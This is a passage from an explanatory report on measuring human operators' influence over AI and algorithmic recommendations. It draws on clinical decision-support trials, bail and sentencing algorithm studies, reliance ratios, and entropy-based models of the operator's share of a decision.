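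Such learning is a good reason to randomise clinicians. If Penda had switched the tool on and off from one visit to the next, clinicians would have carried what they learned into the visits without it, and those visits would no longer have shown what they would do without the AI. The price is precision, because one clinician's visits resemble each other. If differences between clinicians account for a share *ρ* of the variation in decisions, *m* visits to the same clinician are worth only this many independent ones:

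*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The median clinician with the tool contributed 395 visits. If the correlation *ρ* between visits by the same clinician were only 0.02, a value chosen here for illustration, those visits would provide about as much information as 44 independent ones.

To find out whether care improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March, after the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Physicians who rated the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error, and they judged only the notes. OpenAI funded the study and took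 part in the analysis.

A follow-up trial at Penda's 16 clinics, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), again randomised clinicians and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but could be due to chance.

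The raw counts show more treatment failures with the tool and the adjusted odds ratio shows fewer, probably because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, and another contributed 401 without it and 1,088 with it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which matches the adjusted odds ratio and not the counts. A co-author, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial found no evidence of better outcomes, but it could not rule out a small benefit.

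The tool clearly influenced the records in this trial too. Expert reviewers more often rated the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) as appropriate when clinicians had the tool. Researchers can therefore find that a tool substantially influences what operators write down but has no detectable effect on the people they serve.

Agweyu and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. These percentages are acceptance rates, so they overstate the tool's influence if clinicians would have corrected some of the problems anyway. Korom and colleagues found evidence that suggests they would: clinicians whose alerts were hidden began 45% to 50% of visits in red but ended only about 40% in red.

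### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Comparing groups gives an average influence but can't identify the decisions that changed. If the operator answers first, the log contains her own answer, the suggestion and her final answer for the same case. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used this design with 249 people who answered logic questions. They measured how people responded to the AI with several ratios, including the switch fraction:

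switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's

The switch fraction treats good and bad changes alike. Two further ratios separate them, using only the cases in which either the first answer or the suggestion was right, but not both:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after a right suggestion ÷ all wrong first answers that met a right suggestion

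relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite a wrong suggestion ÷ all right first answers that met a wrong suggestion

Suppose the benefits clerk decides 100 files in this way, and an expert later establishes the correct decisions.

| Clerk's first answer | Suggestion | Clerk's final answer | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
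| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

Her baseline agreement is 70%, because she and the software gave the same answer in 70 files before she saw its suggestions. She switched in 18 of the other 30, so her switch fraction is 60% and her final agreement is 88%. Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 16 = 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 14 = 57%. She was right in 78 files before seeing the suggestions and 84 after, and the software was right in 80.

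Both ratios are necessary because a clerk who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, and a clerk who never switches has the reverse. Relative self-reliance also differs from the catch rate. The software was wrong in 20 files and the clerk stopped 8 of these errors, a catch rate of 40%. But she had made 6 of the 12 errors she let through before seeing the suggestion, so the software did not cause them. Raees and Papangelis note that the traditional measure of over-reliance counts all 12.

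The Dane County figures allow a rough comparison with the clerk's. If the recommendation never turned the judge's agreement into disagreement, then it reversed 19% of the judge's disagreements, which is comparable to a switch fraction. The clerk's 60% would be about three times as high, although her baseline agreement is almost the same as the judge's.

For amounts, such as a sum of money or a number of days, researchers use the weight of advice:

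weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (suggestion − first answer)

The operator mentioned earlier, who moved from 100 euros to 150 after a suggestion of 200, has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the suggestion, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the suggestion, and undefined if her first answer already equals it. An average weight can mislead, because an operator who adopts half of the suggestions and ignores the rest also averages 0.5, though she never compromises.

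These ratios need many cases because each uses only a fraction of them. He and colleagues gave people batches of six questions, and the AI was wrong on two in each batch, so one person's relative self-reliance for a batch depends on two answers at most. The ratios also require a known correct answer, which is easy to find for a logic question but sometimes impossible to find for a bail decision.

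### How answering first changes behaviour

An operator who has to answer first must open the file and think before she can rely on the software, which is not how she normally works. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, this requirement and other ways of making people think first reduced over-reliance on AI. If this effect holds, a test with this design will show less AI influence than the same software has on an ordinary day. The operator may also stick to her first answer because she has committed to it.

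Other effects make an operator look more dependent on the AI than she is. If she knows a suggestion is coming, she may put little effort into her first answer, which then understates how well she does without the AI. She may also change an answer simply because she looks at the file twice. An investigator can check for this by asking for a second answer on some files without showing a suggestion. If the operator changes 3% of her answers on those files, some of the changes she makes after seeing a suggestion would also have happened without it.

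Long use of the software is harder to correct for. If the clerk has worked with it for a year, her first answers may already reflect what she learned from it, as the Nairobi clinicians' notes apparently did. Her baseline agreement then describes what she would decide if the software were removed today, rather than what she would have decided if she had never used it.

The published experiments offer limited guidance on how professionals behave. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. An employer can measure the effect of answering first on its own staff by combining the two designs. In a random half of the files, the clerk answers before she sees the suggestion, and in the other half she sees it at once. If her final decisions match the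 software in 88% of the first half and 95% of the second, answering first lowered agreement by 7 points and made her more independent of the software.

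## Testing whether the operator's overrides improve outcomes

A log is enough to measure an operator's influence, because each override that takes effect changes the outcome from what the system would have produced alone. Testing whether those changes were improvements also requires finding out which decision was right.

### Influence without improvement

Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse, and 100 of them are wrong. Because there are only two options, every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a correct one with an error.

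| Clerk | Recommendations overridden | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Finds some errors | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Finds most errors | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |

The last three clerks change equally many outcomes. The one who overrides at random contributes no judgement and nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, because nine in ten of the recommendations she rejects were correct. The clerk who finds some errors is much better than chance, since half of her overrides hit an error and only a tenth of the files contain one. Even so, she leaves as many wrong decisions as the software would have made alone. In general:

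change in wrong decisions = correct suggestions overridden − wrong suggestions overridden

An operator therefore has to be right in more than half of her overrides to reduce the number of errors. The threshold changes if some errors are worse than others. If wrongly refusing benefits is five times as bad as wrongly granting them, a clerk who turns refusals into grants does more good than harm as long as more than one in six of those changes is right.

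To estimate these numbers, an investigator can ask an expert to decide a random sample of the overridden files without seeing the recommendation or the clerk's decision. The investigator can leave out the accepted files, because they would have ended the same way without the clerk. Hospital reviewers did something similar when they judged whether doctors had overridden drug alerts appropriately. No expert can supply the answer for bail decisions, because of the selective labels problem: no one observes what detained defendants would have done if released.

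### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, and recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

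A judge may override because she wants to release more people in general, even if she agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

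effect of the judge's discretion = her misconduct rate − the algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates cover only released defendants. The measure isolates how well a judge chose whom to release, so a judge who only moved the algorithm's cut-off would score zero, even if she changed many outcomes.

The algorithm's misconduct rate is partly unseen, because it would have released some people whom the judge detained. The researchers estimated it in three steps:

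1. **Use the chance assignment of judges.** Which judge heard a case depended on who was on shift. Among people arrested at the same time and place, each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants.
2. **Look at the lenient judges.** Suppose a judge released every defendant whose score fell below some cut-off. Her cases would reveal the misconduct rate of that whole group, and the same rate would apply to the other judges' defendants below the cut-off.
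3. **Extend the line.** Where no judge released everyone below the cut-off, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, fitted a line and read off its value at 100%. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, whose estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%. A judge who released the same share but had a misconduct rate of 16% would have done about two percentage points worse.

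On average, misconduct rates among released defendants were 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm (standard error 0.5). An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The algorithm was only slightly better than releasing people at random. The misconduct rate was 13.8% for the algorithm at its own cut-off, while random release would have produced the rate for all defendants, estimated at 14.7%. The rate among people the judges released was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate, but it would have raised the number of people committing misconduct from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because the judges released only 83% of them.

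These results rely on the extended line. Extending it only as far as the most lenient judge, and assuming the best or worst about the remaining defendants, still leaves at least 87% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. If judges had not been assigned by chance, best-case and worst-case assumptions would have allowed any share from 0% to 98%. Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, since their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half (correlation 0.64 after allowing for chance).

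### What the better judges did differently

An estimated 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The data are too noisy to identify them individually, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who were at least 90% likely to have done worse than the algorithm and everyone else, then compared the two groups.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for defendants with similar scores and records. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better group outperformed the model of its own decisions, which suggests that the additional information helped. The weaker group did worse than its model, so whatever else those judges considered seems to have made their decisions less accurate.

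Much of the additional information came from a report the judges received on each defendant. Compared with the better group, the weaker group more often detained people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, which are weak predictors of misconduct, and more often released people for whom a court officer had noted aggravating factors, which do predict it. The weaker group also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, its release rate fell by 5.6 points (standard error 2.2) over the next four shifts, while the better group's rate hardly changed.

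The weaker judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same risk score. The better judges were 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. Some of their advantage may come from these conditions preventing misconduct rather than from better predictions. The judges would still have contributed that improvement, because the algorithm recommended nothing beyond check-ins by telephone or in person.

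Neither experience nor a law degree predicted which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. An organisation therefore can't choose reviewers by seniority and assume that their overrides will help, and has to measure the results.

### Departures from a sentencing tool in Virginia

Overrides are harder to assess in sentencing than in the city's bail decisions, because sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, while bail judges were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The tool was designed to identify the quarter of eligible offenders least likely to commit another felony and recommend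 them for diversion, which meant probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence.

Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for diversion. The researchers built their own risk score to test whether judges departed from the tool because they spotted risks it missed, and found no sign of this. Age mattered much more, as judges were 6 to 7 points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same risk score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, whether or not the tool recommended diversion. They were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people.

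Being under 30 added 13 points to the tool's risk score, more than the nine points for having been in jail or prison five or more times. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac conclude in the 2024 version of their study that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

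There was no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. Judges' leniency towards young people, who reoffend more often, may partly explain this. The judges had plenty of influence but did not use it well by the tool's own standard.

The tool's own influence faded over time. Stevenson and Doleac measured it by comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off for a diversion recommendation, who were otherwise much alike. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The gap was widest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. The effects of training and novelty may have worn off, or judges may have decided that the tool wasn't useful.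 Judges overrode more recommendations in either case, but this doesn't show whether the later overrides were better.

Plea agreements, rather than judges, may have produced some of these overrides. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often agreed on the sentence in advance. An investigator who credits every override to the person who signs the decision will therefore sometimes measure someone else's influence.

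### Cardiologists reviewing a language model

In medicine, there is some evidence that operators catch a model's mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu et al., 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each case, one of them randomly assigned to use AMIE. AMIE had already filled in the same assessment form, and the cardiologist using it could ask it questions in a chat. Specialists in inherited heart disease then rated both assessments without knowing which one had been made with AMIE's help.

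Clinically significant errors appeared in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4% respectively.

The cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases, or seven patients. In one case, it described excess muscle tissue in the heart's main chamber that the scan report didn't mention, then withdrew the statement when the cardiologist asked about it. In another, it concluded from two conflicting measurements of heart function that one was wrong. AMIE couldn't see the test dates, but the cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had been treated between the two tests.

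O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identified most of the inventions. But the trial can't show what share they caught, because the cardiologists themselves supplied the list of inventions, and any they overlooked would be missing from it.

The trial also had no group in which AMIE decided alone, so it shows that AMIE improved the cardiologists' assessments but not whether the cardiologists improved AMIE's. The specialists could have measured this by rating AMIE's unedited forms alongside the others. The cases were old, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

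### When the AI alone does better

Other trials did test the AI alone, and their results reflected less well on the operators. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4.

| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
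| *From Tool to Teammate*, average accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues, assessments free of significant errors | 75.7% | 86.9% | Not measured |

The difference between the first two columns is what the AI added to the doctors' work, and the difference between the last two is what the doctors added to the AI's. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. They may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked poor questions and never seen the answer that scored 92%, in which case they overrode nothing. The trial didn't test these explanations.

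In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the software showed the clinician's assessment and the AI's side by side and commented on where they differed. The clinicians came closer to the AI's score of 90%, averaging 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. Neither average differed significantly from the AI's score. A better way of working together may therefore reduce the gap between clinicians using AI and the AI alone, though the trial found no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's performance.

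Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work themselves. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so more than nine in ten can't be used to measure what the person added.

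Whether combining a person with an AI improves results depends on which is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 106 experiments in which the combination gained 0.46 over the person alone when the person was stronger, and lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Averages also hide differences between people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. Some may have been lucky, and this count, unlike the bail study, doesn't allow for that.

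*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A person can add less when the AI already has more of her information, or when she mistakes shared information for independent confirmation. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial worked from written cases that GPT-4 could also read, so they had few new facts to contribute. The cardiologists could look at the original scans, while AMIE had only text reports. An operator who receives the same file as the software therefore has less to add, and tests on written cases will tend to understate what a doctor adds at the bedside.

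Graded answers can also overstate the benefit because they do not measure patient outcomes. In the Nairobi trial by Agweyu and colleagues, records were rated better, but treatment failures did not detectably fall.

### Does an operator who overrides badly still have authority?

Most of the bail judges changed many outcomes and made them worse on average. There are two views of whether they held authority.

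On one view, authority is control over the outcome, whether or not the outcome is good. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who picks a bad project has still picked it. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, that person is in jail because of her. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more accurate algorithm, the share who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%, though the judges' decisions were the same. If authority depended on good results, some judges would have lost it only because the algorithm was better, which would be odd.

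On the other view, authority requires informed control, as Zheng and colleagues argue about approvals. Someone who decides by tossing a coin controls the outcome without using her judgement. Institutions also put people in charge of AI systems to prevent mistakes, and an operator who adds mistakes does not serve that purpose.

The second view is right that a coin toss is not judgement, but it goes too far if it demands good results. Effective decision authority rests on the operator's own judgement, even when that judgement is poor. An investigator can tell poor judgement from noise by giving the operator some of her old files again after a few months, with the details disguised. If she overrides the same ones for the same reasons, she is deciding, perhaps badly. If she overrides different files each time, the outcomes depend on her mood or the order of the queue. This was partly true of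 the bail judges who detained more people after an unrelated crime.

Some overrides look bad only because the algorithm scores a single aim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may also weigh deterrence or retribution. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies probably exaggerated judges' errors, because judges who spare a 20-year-old from jail may know the risk and accept it. They expect this reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too.

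Angelova and colleagues anticipated this objection. The law in their city allowed bail judges to consider only misconduct, so a judge with other aims was exceeding her mandate. They also repeated the analysis for defendants grouped by factors such as age, race and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse. The objection is therefore weak for bail in that city but much stronger for sentencing, where the law permits several aims.

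An organisation can list in advance the aims its operators may pursue and ask for a reason with each override. The investigator can then check whether the overrides serve the stated aim. This matters because discretion can serve indefensible aims. In Virginia, among defendants with high risk scores, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences.

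## Calculating the operator's share of a decision

Override rates, agreement rates and error counts each describe one part of the operator's role, but a manager or a court may want a single figure for the whole. The best-developed proposal is in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018). Douer and Meyer call their figure the operator's "responsibility", meaning her causal contribution to the outcome, not blame or legal liability. "Operator's share" is a less loaded name.

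### Entropy and the formula

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. Suppose someone has to guess the benefits clerk's decision on a file before she makes it. If she grants every application, the guess is always right and the entropy is 0. If she grants half of them, no guess is better than tossing a coin and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. If she grants nine in ten, the entropy is 0.47. For a choice *X* whose options have probabilities *p*:

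*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Seeing the software's recommendation, *Y*, usually makes the guess easier. The conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the unpredictability that remains. To calculate it, the investigator takes the entropy of the clerk's decisions on the files with a recommendation to grant, does the same for the files with a recommendation to refuse, and averages the two, weighted by the number of files. Then:

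operator's share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

The operator's share is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the decision, as with a clerk who approves every recommendation, and 1 if the two are independent, so that knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision. One minus the share is Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of how strongly two variables are associated.

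This version applies when the operator makes the final decision. In the general model, *X* becomes the action carried out, and *Y* becomes everything the machine measured, inferred and selected.

### A worked example from Dane County

The Dane County bail trial provides everything the formula needs, because its data include the tool's recommendations even for the cases in which the judge didn't see them. The calculation for the 948 cases with a visible recommendation, using the counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues, goes as follows:

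1. The judge gave 705 signature bonds (74.4%) and imposed cash bail 243 times (25.6%). The entropy of these choices is 0.821.
2. When the tool recommended a signature bond (613 cases), the judge imposed cash bail in 70, or 11.4%. The entropy is 0.512.
3. When the tool recommended cash bail (335 cases), the judge imposed it in 173, or 51.6%. The entropy is 0.999, almost the same as for a coin toss.
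4. The weighted average is (613 × 0.512 + 335 × 0.999) ÷ 948 = 0.684.
5. The judge's share is 0.684 ÷ 0.821, or 83%.

A quicker way to get the same 0.684 is to subtract the entropy of the recommendations, *H*(*Y*), from the entropy of all four combinations together. Two of the later papers on the model mistakenly print *H*(*X*) in place of *H*(*Y*), which gives a wrong answer.

The same steps work for the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation:

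| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the judge's choices | 0.821 | 0.815 |
| Entropy when the tool recommended a signature bond | 0.512 | 0.606 |
| Entropy when the tool recommended cash bail | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Average entropy left | 0.684 | 0.745 |
| **Judge's share** | **83.4%** | **91.4%** |

A recommendation that the judge never saw can't have influenced the decision, so the judge's share in the hidden group should be 100%. The calculated share is lower because the judge and the tool respond to some of the same facts, such as the defendant's criminal record, so the tool's recommendation helps to predict the judge's decision. The formula treats this shared evidence as the tool's influence.

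Only the gap between the groups, 8.1 percentage points, reflects the effect of showing the recommendation. Its standard error is about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 14. In the group that saw the recommendation, the judge's calculated share is 16.6 points below 100%, but about half of that shortfall would exist without the recommendation. An office that shows its recommendations in every case could calculate the 83% but not the 91%, so it would overstate the software's influence. Measuring that influence with entropy therefore still requires hiding the recommendation in some cases.

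### Why the share looks so high

A share of 83% may seem surprising for a judge who departed from the recommendation in only a quarter of cases. The reason is that entropy rises steeply when a choice stops being certain. Suppose the software recommends each of two options half the time, and the operator overrides the same fraction of both kinds of recommendation:

| Recommendations overridden | Operator's share |
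|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% |

Here, a share of 47% means that the operator changed 10% of the cases, not that she decided 47% of them. In the last row, a clerk who always does the opposite of what the software recommends reverses every outcome, yet her share is 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her choice perfectly. Few operators behave like this, but the example shows that the formula measures how predictable an operator's choices are from the recommendations, not how often she follows them.

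The formula can't distinguish a clerk who signs without reading from a careful clerk who always reaches the recommended answer on her own, because both have a share of 0.

### Students sorting rectangles

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people contribute as much as the model predicts. Sixty students played quality control workers. In each trial, they accepted or rejected an item shown as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be taller than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. A small square turned red if a classification system judged the item defective and green if it judged it intact. Students won a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

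The researchers controlled how good each student could be by changing how much the heights overlapped. Half the students had a *d*′ (the measure of ability from signal detection theory) of 1.0, and the other half had 2.3. Each student completed 100 trials with a weak system, which had a *d*′ of 1.0 and was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong one, which had a *d*′ of 2.3 and was right 87% of the time. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice.

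The predictions assume an ideal operator who knows how reliable the system is and combines its verdict with her own observation to earn as many points as possible. The more reliable the system, the stronger the evidence she needs to overrule it. These assumptions determine how often she would reject items after a red or a green signal, which is enough to calculate her share of the decision in advance.

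| | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak operator, weak system | 69% | 77% |
| Weak operator, strong system | 12% | 46% |
| Strong operator, weak system | 87% | 85% |
| Strong operator, strong system | 47% | 60% |

The weak operators with the strong system are the important exception. An ideal operator in their position would have overruled the system on fewer than 2 items in 100, but their 46% share corresponds to overruling it on about 10 in 100. These students reached a *d*′ of 2.0 with the system, compared with 2.3 for the system on its own. They would have done better by following the coloured square every time, so most of their extra overrulings were mistakes.

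The students did notice that one system was better than the other and rated it higher. Douer and Meyer's explanation is that the weak operators overestimated their own ability compared with the system's.

A second experiment with 30 weak operators repeated this condition and got almost the same result, a measured share of 43% against a predicted 12%. It also included an equally capable system that was tuned much more strongly to avoid missing defects and wrongly flagged 65% of the intact items. The model predicted that operators would discount this system's red signals and contribute 73%, and they contributed 85%. An operator's share can therefore rise because the system's designers weigh errors differently from her, even if she is no better at the task.

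Across the six conditions in both experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. A correlation measures only whether the two rise and fall together, so it can be this high despite the gap of more than 30 points in the condition that matters most for AI oversight, where a person supervises a system that performs better than she does. The participants were also mostly engineering students who learned after every trial whether they had been right. Clerks and judges rarely get such feedback, so the shares may not carry over to their work.

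### A share of zero in a cheese factory

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a working dairy in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. If the sensor is faulty and the tank still holds milk, the detergent ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead walk to the tank and look inside, which delays production and costs about 750 shekels.

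False alerts occur about once a month across 30 tanks, so 99.975% of alerts are true. Operators estimated that their memory of whether a tank was empty was right nine times in ten. Even when an operator believes the tank still holds milk, the chance that the alert is false is only about 0.2%. In that case, the expected loss is about 11 shekels if she flushes and 748 if she checks. An ideal operator therefore flushes every time, so her share of the decision is 0.

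The researchers then asked five employees to judge invented incidents. In one, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The one control room operator among the five assigned little responsibility to the operator in the incident, while the other four assigned that operator most or all of it. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five answers are only anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate how a person can be blamed for a decision that the system in effect made.

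However, the zero depends heavily on the assumption about memory. Checking becomes worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%. A tank lasts four hours on average, so someone who clearly remembers filling it half an hour ago has far better evidence than a general impression that is right nine times in ten. The supervisor in the invented incident had this knowledge but was out of the room, and colleagues faulted the operator for not consulting him. A share of 0 describes what an operator with a vague memory should do with a typical alert, so it doesn't show whether this operator should have asked.

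### Judging a single past decision

The share is an average over many decisions, and entropy cannot be calculated for a single one. After an accident, however, investigators want to know about one decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for this purpose.

Their example is an operator who ignores an alarm. Judging by the alarm alone, the chance of a real problem is 72%. Judging by her own reading alone, it is 1%. Combining both with Bayes' rule gives 8%, much closer to her own estimate than to the system's. The first measure compares these distances:

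information share = distance from the system's estimate ÷ (distance from the system's estimate + distance from her own)

The distances (technically, Jensen–Shannon distances between probability distributions) are 0.58 and 0.16, so she supplied about 79% of the information behind a sensible decision.

The other measure rates how reasonable her action was. It divides *e* raised to the expected payoff of the action she chose by *e* raised to the expected payoff of the best action. Ignoring the alarm was the best choice here, so she scores 1 even if there was a real problem, as there would be in 8% of such cases. This helps protect operators from being judged in hindsight. But the score depends on the units of the payoffs. An action one point worse than the best scores 0.37, but it scores practically 0 if the investigator records the payoffs in tenths of a point. Both measures also require the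 investigator to reconstruct what the operator saw and knew at the time.

### What the formula leaves out

Wrong overrides count towards an operator's share as much as right ones. Of the clerks who each overrode 100 of 1,000 recommendations, one was right in 80 of her overrides and another in only 10. Both have a share of 47% if their overrides fall evenly on grants and refusals and the software recommends each equally often, because the formula does not depend on which decisions were correct. An operator who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%. Anyone who publishes a share should therefore also publish evidence on whether the overrides helped.

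The simple version also works only for choices with few options. Two options give four combinations to count, but fifty possible payment amounts give 2,500, and most logs would have few cases in each. Sparse data lower the calculated share, because a decision looks perfectly predictable when its combination of circumstances occurs only once. The formula also fails for an operator who always makes the same choice, because it then divides zero by zero.

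The model assumes that the operator and the system stay the same over the period measured. If the clerk tires or learns, or the vendor updates the software, the average for the year may not be accurate for any single month. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly and checking whether it stabilizes.

The model also leaves out time within a single decision. In the original example, a weapon that selects its own targets, the model gives the operator the same share whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it, because her information and options are the same in both cases. Douer and Meyer note that this holds only if time is ignored. In practice, an operator with two seconds to react has much less control over a weapon that fires by default than over one that waits for approval.

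### Human contribution to AI-assisted writing

Written text has too many possible versions to count, but a language model can supply the missing probabilities. Such a model assigns a probability to every word given the words before it. The surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely text has a high surprisal. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use it to estimate how much of an AI-written text comes from the person's prompt:

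human contribution = 1 − (surprisal of the text given the prompt ÷ surprisal of the text without it)

If a text has a surprisal of 200 without the prompt and 50 with it, the person's contribution is 75%. This formula credits the writer with the part of the text that her input predicts, whereas Douer and Meyer credit the operator with whatever the machine's suggestion doesn't predict.

The scores followed the expected order when the person supplied a full draft, a summary, a title or only a subject. In two real conversations with ChatGPT, a request to edit a text scored 92.86% and a request for creative writing scored 16.14%. Human judges agreed with the measure's ranking in 95.93% of 1,500 comparisons. However, Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the hardest ones. They also warn against equating the score with creativity or authorship.

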